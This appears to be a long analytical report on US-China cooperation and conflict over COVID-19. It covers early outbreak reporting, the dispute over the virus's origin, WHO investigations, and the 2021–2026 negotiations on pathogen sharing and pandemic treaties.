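Bao-Ping Zhu, who held the adviser's post in China CDC from 2007 to 2011, says in AsAmNews' *Trump eliminated disease outbreak expert in China before the coronavirus pandemic* that governments "could have moved much faster" with someone in the post. Scott McNabb, a former US CDC epidemiologist, told Reuters that the problem was Chinese censorship, not a lack of Americans. Tom Frieden, a former US CDC director, told Greenberg only that more staff might have brought critical information sooner.

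The value of a few days was large. The Associated Press calculated from China CDC's later data that the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 in the 28 days between January 2 and January 30. At that average rate, the growth in one week was

100^(7/28) ≈ 3.2 to 200^(7/28) ≈ 3.8.

If Zhong had made his announcement a week earlier and the government had still locked Wuhan down three days after it, the outbreak would have been roughly a quarter to a third as large at the time of the lockdown. The benefit would have been greater if the virus spread faster before the lockdown than after it.

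It is less clear that an American adviser in Beijing could have brought the announcement forward. The adviser would have heard about the outbreak by December 31, but by then anyone who read ProMED had too. The important missing fact was that the virus spread between people, which China CDC's teams got wrong after visiting Wuhan. An adviser who relied on those teams would probably have repeated their mistake.

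The best argument for the adviser is that the program's trainees went to outbreak sites, so someone who knew them might have heard doubts that never reached an official report. The embassy's contacts did pass on some information despite their instructions, and an office of 47 people would have had more contacts than one of 14. Resident staff also do not need an invitation to enter the country, whereas Redfield's experts waited for one that never came. But resident staff would still have needed permission to investigate in Wuhan.

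Redfield's response to Gao's warning on January 8 is stronger evidence against the claim. If the account of the call is accurate, the head of US CDC learned the most important fact about the virus 12 days before China announced it, through the kind of personal contact that the staff were supposed to provide. The warning led to no public alarm. Redfield could not verify what Gao had told him, or easily repeat it without exposing Gao. More staff might have collected evidence to back up the warning and made it easier to act on.

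Governments also made poor use of the warnings they received openly. Azar first briefed Trump about the epidemic on January 18. The US CDC told Americans to prepare for an outbreak at home on February 25, almost four weeks after WHO declared an emergency. WRVO (2021) reported that the Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" for national governments.

The United States therefore probably lost some information and perhaps a few days because of the cuts. They do not explain why China withheld case data, or why most countries waited after January 30. With a better-staffed office, the United States might have been able to respond earlier, but its response to clear public warnings gives little reason to think it would have.

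### The entry ban and the February mission

Trump and Xi were on good terms for most of January. They had just concluded a trade agreement, and on January 24 Trump thanked Xi on Twitter and praised China's "efforts and transparency." On January 30 he said that the relationship had perhaps never been better. Despite this, China left American offers of experts unanswered that month, and no US CDC team got into Wuhan.

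On January 31, Trump barred most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days from entering the US, effective February 2. The order exempted permanent residents and most close relatives of Americans. US citizens returning from Hubei, the province around Wuhan, faced up to 14 days of compulsory quarantine. WHO had advised against travel restrictions on January 30.

The ban hurt China badly, but unlike the bans on southern Africa after Omicron, it did not simply punish honest reporting. China had itself stopped travel out of Wuhan, and for three weeks its officials had played down the risk. In early January, WHO's emergencies chief, Michael Ryan, had told colleagues that the best way to protect China was to let WHO analyze the data independently, because otherwise other countries would doubt the official account and "take action accordingly." Withholding the data thus made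 harsh restrictions more likely.

Xi agreed on January 28 to admit international experts, and the WHO mission ran from February 16 to 24. It included two Americans, Weigong Zhou of US CDC and Clifford Lane of NIH. By then China had reported more than 75,000 cases, according to a Reuters story in Taipei Times (2020). The mission judged that China's lockdown had quickly reduced the spread of the virus. As in 2003, China accepted American specialists on a WHO team after declining a bilateral US team. But during SARS it had accepted about 40 US CDC staff in Beijing.

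### Blame, private contacts and the notice to WHO

American and Chinese officials turned to blaming each other publicly as the virus spread in the United States. On February 25, the day the US CDC warned Americans to prepare, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused China of mishandling the epidemic by censoring doctors and journalists. On March 12, Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, suggested on Twitter that the US Army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan. American military athletes had competed in the city the previous October, but Zhao offered no sound evidence that any of them had carried the virus. Trump then began calling the virus the "Chinese virus."

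China soon announced that it would expel American journalists from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, according to Taylor. This removed some of the outsiders who might report on a future outbreak. By spring Trump was promoting the claim that the virus came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which made it much harder to investigate the source later.

In 2020 both governments had something to gain from blaming the other, whereas during SARS Washington had not. Trump faced an election and a growing epidemic. Chinese officials had to explain why they had reprimanded Li Wenliang, who died of COVID-19 on February 7 at the age of 33. China's highest court had already criticized the police over the eight "rumor" cases.

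Scientists and doctors in the two countries kept talking to each other. Even at the height of the pandemic, American doctors consulted colleagues in Wuhan about treatment, Seligsohn writes in Eco-Business' *Broken China-US relations put the world's health at risk*. By January 30, researchers had published at least 54 papers on the new disease, many of them from China, and these gave foreign doctors early descriptions of its symptoms and spread. Chinese companies and their founders also sent supplies. Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, sent the United States 500,000 test kits and a million masks in March. These contacts saved time and probably lives, but they depended on people who could act without government approval, so they could not provide what the state controlled, such as virus samples or the records of the first patients.

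The US government then cut some of the ties between American and Chinese scientists. In April 2020 NIH stopped funding a coronavirus project that EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research group, ran with Chinese institutions. Klein reports that in the same month NIH set up a partnership with drug companies to plan research on treatments and left China out. Ren, who had sent the genome to GenBank in December, had received American money through EcoHealth Alliance, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Such grants thus reached a scientist who had important information early, though this does not show that the funding led Ren to submit the sequence.

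On May 29 Trump announced that the United States would cut ties with WHO, accusing it of helping China hide the outbreak. The recordings that the Associated Press obtained suggest instead that China had told WHO little and that WHO officials were pressing for more. The United States was WHO's largest donor, giving about $450 million a year, and Xi had promised $2 billion over two years to fight the pandemic.

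The United States gave formal notice on July 6, 2020, that it would withdraw from the World Health Organization a year later. Leaving would have closed the only route through which China had admitted American specialists in both 2003 and 2020. President Biden cancelled the notice when he took office in January 2021.

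## The dispute over where COVID-19 came from, 2020–2026

When President Biden cancelled the American withdrawal from WHO in January 2021, an international team was already in Wuhan to study where the virus had come from. Almost six years later, the origin is still uncertain. Most of the published scientific evidence points to an animal source, three US agencies lean toward a laboratory accident, and the Chinese government controls most of the records that could settle the question.

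### Market or laboratory

One hypothesis is that the virus passed to people from an animal at or near Wuhan's Huanan seafood market, which also sold live wild animals. The virus descends from bat viruses, but another species may have carried it to the city. The rival hypothesis is that the outbreak began with an accident linked to research, either in a Wuhan laboratory or on a trip to collect viruses. This hypothesis does not require that anyone altered the virus, because a researcher could have caught a natural bat virus.

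The fullest review of both is WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by a panel of outside experts called SAGO. The panel found no good evidence for two other ideas, that imported frozen food brought the virus to Wuhan or that scientists deliberately engineered it.

The case for an animal source starts with the early patients. Chinese investigators identified 174 people in Wuhan who fell ill in December 2019. Among those whose movements they knew, about a third had a link to the Huanan market. The biologist Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the patients' homes and found that an unexpectedly large share lived close to the market, even among those with no known link to it.

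Traders in Wuhan had been selling 38 species of live animals, including raccoon dogs, civets and mink, all of which can catch the virus. After the authorities closed the market on January 1, 2020, investigators swabbed its stalls, cages and drains, and 73 of 923 samples contained the virus. Swabs from stalls that sold wild animals contained genetic traces of raccoon dogs, sometimes alongside large amounts of virus.

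The early virus also came in two slightly different lineages, and swabs from the market contained both. Jonathan Pekar and colleagues estimate that the first lineage entered people around November 18, 2019, and the second days or weeks later. If the virus crossed into people more than once, a market with infected animals explains it more easily than two separate laboratory accidents.

The main weakness of this hypothesis is that nobody has found an infected animal. Investigators took 457 samples from animals in and around the market and all tested negative, but the animals were mostly rats, strays and carcasses. Traders had probably removed the raccoon dogs by then. The cluster of patients may also be misleading, because doctors at first looked for people with a link to the market. An infected person could have brought the virus into the crowded market, where it then spread. SAGO could not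 tell whether the market was the source or only the place where the outbreak grew.

The case for a laboratory accident starts with geography. The closest known relatives of the virus come from bats in southwestern China and Laos, far from Wuhan, but the Wuhan Institute of Virology collected and studied such viruses. It held a sample of one whose genome is 96.1 percent identical to that of the COVID-19 virus. That sounds close, but the genome has about 30,000 letters, so the two differ at roughly

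0.039 × 30,000 ≈ 1,200 places.

US intelligence agencies estimate that a direct parent of SARS-CoV-2 would be more than 99 percent similar to it, which means fewer than 300 genetic differences. Nobody has shown that the institute, or anyone else, had such a virus before the outbreak.

Supporters of the laboratory hypothesis also point to a 12-letter stretch of the gene for the virus's outer spike. This stretch creates a "furin cleavage site," which helps the virus enter human cells. The virus's close relatives lack this site, and laboratories have been inserting such sites into coronaviruses since 2006. But similar sites occur naturally in more distantly related coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS, and coronaviruses often swap genetic material.

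Laboratory safety is a more serious concern. In 2025 scientists at the institute described experiments on a bat coronavirus that can enter human cells. They had worked at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four levels, with some extra precautions. SAGO advised countries to consider treating such viruses as more dangerous. Chinese laboratories had also had earlier accidents, including one in 2004, when the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory and infected several people.

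Most of this evidence shows only that a laboratory leak was possible. US agencies reported in 2023 that they had no direct evidence of a safety incident, or of the virus, at a Wuhan laboratory before the pandemic. The genetic comparison that identified the 1977 flu as a laboratory product found no similar signs in the COVID-19 virus, but it would not detect a leak in which a researcher caught a natural virus.

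An animal source is therefore the more likely explanation. Its supporters cite several independent findings about the virus and its first victims. But nobody outside China has inspected the laboratories' records, so the lack of direct evidence for an accident is weaker evidence against one than it would be after a proper search.

| Missing evidence | Would support an animal source | Would support a laboratory accident | What China has provided |
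|---|---|---|---|
| Samples and sequences from early patients | First infections among animal traders or farmers | First infections among laboratory staff or their contacts | Some sequences, but not about 500 others from January and February 2020 |
| Laboratory records | Complete inventories with no close relative, and healthy staff | A near-identical virus in the freezers, or a sick researcher | Spoken assurances |
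| Records and tests from the farms that supplied the market | Infected animals, or antibodies in farm workers | Thorough testing that finds nothing | Names of supplying regions, and negative tests of other animals |

SAGO thinks some of this work is still possible where laboratories have kept old samples, but the animals on sale in 2019 are long dead.

### The joint study and its terms

On April 21, 2020, the state of Missouri filed a lawsuit seeking damages from nine Chinese defendants, including the government, the Communist Party and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The claims included conducting an abnormally dangerous activity and hoarding protective equipment, according to Conflict of Laws (2025), a legal blog. WHO's members did not ask for a study of the virus's source until May.

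China and WHO agreed on the study's terms that July. Chinese scientists would do the first round of research, and a joint team with equal numbers of Chinese and foreign experts would review it and plan what came next. These terms got foreign experts into Wuhan, but they also meant the report needed the Chinese side's agreement.

The visit lasted from January 14 to February 10, 2021, according to WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021). The visitors did not inspect the Wuhan Institute of Virology but questioned its staff, who said its procedures were sound. In March the joint team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely." Peter Ben Embarek, who led the foreign experts, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention the laboratory theory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

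Tedros said on the day of publication that the team had struggled to get raw data and had not examined the laboratory question thoroughly enough. The United States and 13 other governments made a similar complaint.

The team's other, more useful recommendations were to test stored blood from Wuhan, re-examine about 76,000 medical files and trace the market's animals back to their farms. Chinese scientists tested 43,850 blood samples that donors had given before 2020 and reported no antibodies to the virus, which suggests that it was not circulating widely before December 2019. They published nothing on the supplying farms.

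In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of Wuhan's laboratories. Zeng Yixin, a vice minister at China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan within a week, saying it went against common sense and science.

### Reasons for refusing and for pressing

Chinese officials have cited privacy, sovereignty and equal treatment as reasons for limiting access. Zeng said that China could not hand over some patient data in full because of privacy. China's biosecurity law, in force since April 2021, asserts the state's sovereignty over human genetic material and biological resources in the country. On equal treatment, China's ambassador in Geneva asked WHO in August 2021 to investigate two American sites, the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick and the University of North Carolina. According to WHO, when its officials later asked to audit the Wuhan laboratories, China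 proposed investigations in other countries that had done similar research.

Privacy is a fair reason to withhold names and hospital records, but it does not cover the farms that supplied the market or a laboratory's inventory of viruses. China's right to refuse as a sovereign state does not justify refusing. Equal treatment is the strongest reason in principle, since American laboratories also alter coronaviruses, although the outbreak began in Wuhan and not near Fort Detrick. Washington dismissed the demand for equal treatment. If it had offered to open an American laboratory on the same terms, it would have lost little and might have learned whether China's demand was sincere.

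American officials had several reasons to press China about the origin of COVID-19. They wanted to prevent another pandemic. They needed to know whether research like the Wuhan Institute of Virology's was too dangerous, because the United States had helped pay for some of it through EcoHealth Alliance. They also wanted someone to answer for more than a million American deaths. The first two aims call for an inquiry in which people can safely admit mistakes, but the third gives the Chinese government a reason to hide them.

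### What the intelligence agencies concluded

In May 2021 Biden ordered a 90-day review of the intelligence. The agencies split, and have stayed split.

| Date | Animal source | Research accident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, low confidence | One agency, moderate confidence | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI, moderate confidence; Department of Energy, low confidence | CIA and one other |
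| January 2025 | No announced change | CIA joins, low confidence | One other |

Almost all the agencies thought the virus had not been genetically engineered, and all rejected the idea that it was a biological weapon.

The CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with "low confidence", meaning that the evidence was deficient, inconclusive or contradictory (Fortune, 2025). The agency still considered both origins plausible. The Biden administration had asked for the assessment, and Trump's CIA director, John Ratcliffe, released it two days after taking office. The CIA had no new intelligence, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. Its change of position is weak evidence about the virus's origin, because its analysts had reinterpreted what they already knew.

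The United States has also kept evidence from WHO. Tedros said in 2025 that neither WHO nor SAGO had seen other governments' intelligence reports or the data behind them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. Intelligence agencies have good reason to protect their sources, but SAGO could not check the American conclusions, just as it could not check China's assurances.

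### The market data that appeared and vanished

The most informative evidence since 2021 became public almost by accident. In early 2023 Chinese scientists briefly uploaded genetic data from the market swabs to the GISAID database, according to SBS's *WHO urges China to release all data after new clue found*. Scientists abroad downloaded the data before it disappeared from the database, found traces of raccoon dogs in it and told WHO. SAGO had not known the data existed until then, although the samples dated from January 2020.

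China CDC's metagenomics data show that susceptible animals and the virus had been in the same stalls. They cannot show that the animals were infected, since a sick trader could have contaminated a cage. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* describes the data as further evidence of a possible source of human infections, but not as proof.

GISAID's managers then accused the foreign scientists of breaking the database's terms by publishing their analysis while the Chinese team's paper was under review. The scientists replied that they had offered to collaborate. In this case, terms meant to speed up sharing protected a team that had kept important data to itself for three years. The Chinese team's paper appeared in *Nature* that April.

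### Two official stories and an unfinished report

In April 2025 each government published its own account. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents five arguments for a laboratory origin:

- The virus has a feature not found in nature.
- All cases stem from a single introduction into people.
- Wuhan has China's leading laboratory for SARS-like viruses, with a record of risky research at inadequate safety levels.
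- Researchers there fell ill in the autumn of 2019.
- Evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now.

The argument about Wuhan's laboratory is the strongest of these. The first argument is wrong if it refers to the furin cleavage site, which other natural coronaviruses have, and Pekar and colleagues dispute the second. The illnesses prove little without test results. One researcher whom some accounts name as an early patient tested negative in 2020, according to personal communications that the virologist Edward Holmes has cited. The last argument would be stronger if someone had published a search of the supplying farms.

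In its white paper, China's State Council Information Office said the country's part in the search was finished. It attributed the outbreak to frozen products from abroad but cited no new evidence, and SAGO disagreed that the work was done. Neither government blamed its own side for starting the pandemic, although the White House did blame American officials for steering the debate.

SAGO published its report on June 27, 2025, after 52 meetings. It judged that the weight of the evidence favored an animal source, but it could neither confirm nor exclude a laboratory accident. According to WHO (2025), China had not shared hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan, or information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

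The panel's Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked not to be listed as authors, and a Brazilian member, Carlos Morel, resigned two weeks before publication. A Cuban author signed but objected to evaluating the laboratory hypothesis at all. *COVID's origins*, a comment in *Nature* by 23 of the 27 original members, repeats that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal source. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) quotes a critic as saying the panel's report "adds almost nothing" to earlier independent work. The criticism is mostly true, but SAGO had no power to collect evidence, and its list of missing data is the clearest guide to what an inquiry would need.

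### American records, 2026

In 2026 the dispute in Washington focused increasingly on the conduct of American officials. U.S. Right to Know's *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency* reports that James Erdman, a CIA officer, testified to a Senate committee in May that agency analysts had repeatedly favored a laboratory origin and that managers had altered their findings. The CIA dismissed the testimony as political theater. Erdman acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up.

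In June Tulsi Gabbard, the departing director of national intelligence, released nearly 400 pages of records. The most important was a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore, an American government laboratory. *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a nonprofit that sues for such records, describes it in detail. Livermore's analysts listed four conditions for the release of an altered virus: a closely related virus to start from, the tools to modify it, experiments with the human receptor the virus uses, and safety failures. They judged that all four existed at the Wuhan institute in 2019.

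But they gave equal weight to three scenarios: an altered virus that leaked, a natural virus that leaked, and natural emergence outside any laboratory. They did not conclude that a leak had happened. Gabbard's Office of the Director of National Intelligence nevertheless treated a leak as fact in *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, and accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious-disease institute, of manipulating the intelligence assessments. The emails in the release show that officials discussed Fauci and heard briefings from him, but they do not show that he manipulated the assessments.

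The release of Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the argument in July (Carlson, 2026, *Animal spillover?*, NPR). At a Senate hearing that month, Republicans pressed Fauci over funding for research in Wuhan. He refused to answer, and Democrats accused the committee of a vendetta (The Star, 2026, *Fauci refuses to answer questions at heated US Senate hearing*). In late November, a retired CIA officer disputed the government's claim that it could release no more, saying the intelligence reports were still readable after redaction (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

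These records may show whether American officials treated the laboratory hypothesis fairly, but they are unlikely to show where the virus came from, because the early samples, farm records and laboratory notebooks are in China.

### How blame changed the value of data

Early patient records help scientists learn how an outbreak started and how to stop the next one. Once the origin of COVID-19 became a question of blame, those records also became potential evidence against the Chinese government. After Missouri sued the Wuhan institute, a scientist who asked for its staff health records was asking for something Missouri's lawyers would also have wanted. Chinese officials had reason to hear the request as an accusation, whatever the scientist intended.

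The rule for sharing samples describes this choice too. A government shares if the benefit B plus the penalty for refusing, C, exceeds the drawbacks K. For origin data, most of K is expected blame:

K = q × L

Here q is the government's own estimate of the chance that the records implicate it, and L is the loss if they do. Suppose that B + C = 3 and q = 0.1. If L is 20, then K is 2 and the government shares. If lawsuits and demands for compensation raise L to 50, K rises to 5 and the government refuses, although it is still 90 percent sure of its innocence. These numbers are only illustrative, but the American review of 2021 similarly attributed Beijing's conduct partly to its own uncertainty about where an investigation might lead and partly to frustration at political pressure.

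China's refusal to share records is therefore poor evidence of a laboratory leak. It has withheld the market's supply records as well as the laboratories' files, and the supply records might clear the laboratories. It has reason to hide both. Selling wild animals in such markets is illegal in China, so proof of an animal source would expose a failure of enforcement. A government confident in its laboratories might accept that embarrassment to escape the larger one of a suspected leak, if its officials had traced the animals in time and kept the results. SAGO found at least one Chinese result hard to believe. Scientists had reported no infections among more than 32,000 animal samples from 18 provinces, although the virus had infected many species elsewhere.

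China behaved differently after SARS. When that disease reappeared at the end of 2003, the authorities tested 18 animals at a Guangdong market and found the virus in 14. They then tested civet farms in 12 provinces, and scientists published the results. SARS had done far less damage than COVID-19, and nobody was suing China for billions of dollars, so L was small. The two cases differ in other ways, but they suggest that Chinese institutions can trace an animal source when the answer would not do China too much harm.

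The lawsuits also gave Beijing a way to retaliate. A federal judge awarded Missouri roughly $25 billion in March 2025, after the Chinese defendants did not appear in court. The judgment did not address the virus's origin, because only the claim about hoarding protective equipment had survived. When the state sought federal help to collect the money, it learned of a suit in a Wuhan court demanding a public apology and more than $50 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit* describes it as a defamation case whose defendants include two former Missouri attorneys general, one now a senator and the other a senior FBI official. The plaintiffs say the claims of a cover-up were disinformation.

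### Could the inquiry have been kept apart from blame?

Air-accident investigators have dealt with this problem for decades. Under an annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, who can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders. The lead country should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. Courts handle compensation separately, and under another treaty airlines owe passengers' families a set amount without proof of fault.

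The system has worked between the United States and China even when relations were poor. In March 2022, a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. China led the investigation and admitted American experts, and a US government laboratory helped recover the cockpit recording. The two countries did not have to negotiate whether the Americans could come, because the rules already entitled them to take part.

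After the same crash, rules set in advance gave foreign experts access to the wreckage and the recorders, but they could not make a government publish an embarrassing conclusion. American officials soon told The Wall Street Journal that the flight data suggested someone in the cockpit had deliberately brought the aircraft down. Three years after the crash, China had still not published a final report.

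An outbreak is also harder to investigate than a crash. No recorder captures the first infection, and cleaning a market, though necessary, destroys evidence. Every country with an airline expects to be on both sides of a crash investigation eventually, so each has reason to treat the others fairly. Pandemics are too rare to create that habit. Airlines are insured against crashes, but nobody insures a government against a disaster like COVID-19, which cost at least $11 trillion worldwide. A crash is also likely to be the fault of a company or crew, whereas both hypotheses about Wuhan pointed to the Chinese state, through either its institutions or its failure to enforce the law.

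By the time WHO's members asked for an inquiry, it was probably too late to separate it from blame. If rules had already been in place, foreign experts might have reached Wuhan within weeks, when the market's suppliers could still be traced and their animals tested. They would have been less likely to get the laboratory's files, because China could have lost so much by sharing them.

In 2024 WHO took one step toward such rules by publishing a framework, which SAGO designed, for investigating any new pathogen. It sets out six lines of work: the first cases, human studies, animals, the environment, genetics and laboratory safety. Because every investigation would include a laboratory review, asking for one would no longer single out a country as a suspect. But the framework is only guidance, and a government can still refuse to follow it.

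## Pathogen sharing and health treaties after COVID-19, 2021–2026

After the dispute over Wuhan, WHO's members tried to agree on better rules before the next pandemic. By December 2026 they had amended the International Health Regulations and adopted a new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement. But countries could not sign the treaty yet because its rules on sharing pathogens were unfinished. The United States had rejected the amendments and left WHO.

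### A higher level of emergency

The United States started the revision of the Regulations in January 2022 by proposing amendments of its own. WHO's members adopted a package by consensus in June 2024. It adds a level of alarm above the existing public health emergency of international concern. WHO's director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency" if a communicable disease meets four conditions:

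- It is spreading widely to and within several countries.
- It is overwhelming their health systems.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, including to travel and trade.
- It requires rapid, coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies.

A high risk is enough to meet any of the first three, so the director-general can act before hospitals are full. The amendments also created a committee of states to oversee how governments carry out the rules, and a mechanism to coordinate funding. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) credits the amendments with better detection of threats and better access to money and medical products. In the reporting rule, better access raises B, the help that follows a report.

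The amendments came into force on September 19, 2025, but they do not bind the United States. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had rejected them on July 18, according to the US health department's press release *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). They objected that the wording was vague and gave WHO too much influence over national decisions. The second objection is weak because governments can still ignore WHO's recommendations.

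### What manufacturers would owe

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, four months after President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO. Article 12 sets up a system for pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), under which countries would share samples and sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential and manufacturers would provide benefits in return (WHO, 2025). The Agreement puts the two duties "on an equal footing" but leaves the details to an annex. Governments cannot sign the Agreement until WHO's assembly adopts that annex, and sixty of them must then ratify the Agreement before it takes effect.

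The Agreement already fixes the most valuable benefit, but only for the worst case.

| Situation | What participating manufacturers would owe | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic emergency | A target of 20 percent of their vaccines, drugs and tests as they make them, with at least 10 percent free and the rest at affordable prices | Fixed in the Agreement |
| International emergency short of a pandemic | "Options" for access to their products | Left to the annex |
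| Smaller outbreaks and quiet periods | "Options" such as training, joint research and licenses for manufacturers in developing countries | Left to the annex |

A company that makes 50 million doses a month during a pandemic emergency would aim to reserve 10 million for WHO, at least 5 million of them free. WHO would distribute them by risk and need. Manufacturers would take on these duties by signing contracts with WHO, as they do under the 2011 influenza framework. The new system would also cover genetic sequences, which the framework's contracts do not.

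The system gives countries a good reason to join but a weaker reason to send any particular sample. For a single sample, the benefit is roughly

B = r × (V₁ − V₀).

Here r is the chance that the pathogen leads to an event that triggers benefits. V₁ is what the country receives in that event if it sent the sample, and V₀ is what it receives if it did not. Because WHO distributes by need, a country earns no extra doses for supplying the virus, and V₁ exceeds V₀ mainly because an early sample may bring the vaccine sooner. Suppose that V₁ is 100, V₀ is 90 and r is 0.01. Then B, which equals r(V₁ − V₀), is 0.1, and a country that puts the drawbacks of sending, K, at 1 will keep its sample. If smaller emergencies also triggered benefits and r rose to 0.15, B would be 1.5 and the country would send it. These numbers are illustrative, but they help explain why developing countries want benefits to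 start well before a pandemic.

### Who would hand over what

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes the September 2026 talks for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. Negotiators broadly agreed on the sequence of events:

1. A country that detects a pathogen identifies it and assesses the risk.
2. It notifies WHO.
3. Designated laboratories and databases make the samples and sequences available.
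4. Each sample and sequence carries a permanent identifier, so that others can trace where it came from and who has used it.

They did not agree to make any of this a legal duty for countries. Many developed countries want a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen. The European Union worries that a government might otherwise find one and stay silent because nobody is ill yet. Other countries want the risk assessment to come first, because scientists may find a new virus in a remote animal population where it threatens no one. Both concerns are reasonable, but a government could use an open-ended risk assessment to delay, as officials can under the 2005 Regulations.

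Countries also disagree about the scope of the system. Some developed countries want access to pathogens that could cause an international emergency but not a pandemic, without promising vaccines or drugs for such an emergency. A delegate from a developing country told Third World Network that countries could not accept a duty to share on those terms. An Ebola outbreak confined to one region, for example, would probably not count as a pandemic emergency, however many people it killed there.

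### Two models and one argument about leverage

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), written for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, compares two rival designs that negotiators were considering in July 2026. Under the Africa Group's "federated" model, countries or regions keep control of their samples and raw data. A manufacturer must accept the country's or region's terms and sign a benefit contract with WHO before it gets access. The EU's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with different conditions for different users. Both models rely on a laboratory network coordinated by WHO and include binding contracts.

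Countries disagree about when the contracts should apply and who should write them. More than 80 states, mainly from the Africa Group and a coalition called the Group for Equity, submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. They want benefits settled before anyone receives a pathogen. The EU and other industrialized countries argue that full obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and push users to find pathogens elsewhere. Developing countries remember that rich countries bought up the first COVID-19 vaccines. Pakistan's delegate put their position in terms close to the sample rule: "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

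Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks both sides are wrong to rely on access to samples as leverage for benefit sharing. A threat to withhold samples is weak because a company can often get the same pathogen from another country, and it may be impractical to prove which sample led to which vaccine. Love, whose organization, Knowledge Ecology International, works on access to medicines, wants governments to enforce benefit sharing when a company seeks approval to sell its product.

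H7N9 supports the first part of this argument. When China withheld its viruses, the US CDC made a candidate vaccine virus from a Hong Kong strain. Pakistan's delegate answered that finding a pathogen somewhere is not the same as getting it quickly and lawfully. That is true early in an outbreak, when only one country has the virus, but that country's advantage may last only days. The weakness of Love's alternative is that it depends on governments with large drug markets enforcing the rule against their own companies, and the United States, which has the largest market, is outside the talks.

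On May 22, 2026, WHO's assembly gave negotiators another year and told them to also develop the contracts. A special session could have adopted the annex in late 2026, but few negotiators expected one. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had helped conclude the main Agreement, joined the ninth round, which ran from November 2 to 13 and ended without a finished text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the May 2027 assembly as the new target.

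### The United States leaves WHO

The United States' withdrawal from WHO took effect on January 22, 2026, after a year's notice. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) cites WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, and its inability to resist political influence from member states. According to HHS's *Fact Sheet*, the US government stopped funding WHO, recalled US staff, and left WHO's committees and technical groups. In recent years the United States had paid about $111 million in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions a year.

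The damage to the global influenza network began before the formal exit. Daskalakis, the former US CDC official, told NPR that the agency received 427 flu samples from 12 countries between February and July 2025. That was 60 percent fewer samples and 65 percent fewer countries than in the same months of 2024. NPR's *Why next year's flu shot might not be as good* (2025) reports that by the end of August the agency had received two candidate vaccine viruses instead of the usual dozen or so.

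Much of the drop was due to a shortage of money. WHO pays to ship many of the samples, and the American withdrawal reduced its budget, so shipments to the whole network fell. After some high-income countries paid for their own shipments, WHO reported in February 2026 that the number of shared viruses had risen again. Wariness of the United States may explain some of the drop in Atlanta, as Daskalakis suspected, but the recovery suggests that the shortage of money was easier to fix than a loss of trust would have been.

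US CDC scientists joined the February 2026 meeting in Istanbul that chose strains for the next northern hemisphere flu vaccine, but only by video. The US health department said they would provide expertise and data, and that this did not change the US withdrawal from WHO. NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026) reports that the chosen strains included a Pennsylvania virus that US CDC had analyzed. In September, WHO picked viruses from Missouri and Pennsylvania for the 2027 southern hemisphere vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*. So far, American data still shape the vaccine, but Jernigan worries that scientists who attend only by video will gradually lose influence over the choice of strains.

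The flu network is therefore one of the few places where American and Chinese government laboratories still work on the same task. WHO still lists a collaborating center in each country. Neither center needs a bilateral agreement to take part or a presidential meeting to approve each exchange.

### Samples in return for aid

The United States has meanwhile built its own system for getting pathogen samples. Under its America First Global Health Strategy of September 2025, it negotiates bilateral agreements with countries that receive American health aid. A draft agreement that Health Policy Watch obtained would require these countries to send samples and sequences of dangerous pathogens within five days of detection. The obligation would last 25 years, although the aid would run only from 2026 to 2030, according to the outlet's article *US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens*.

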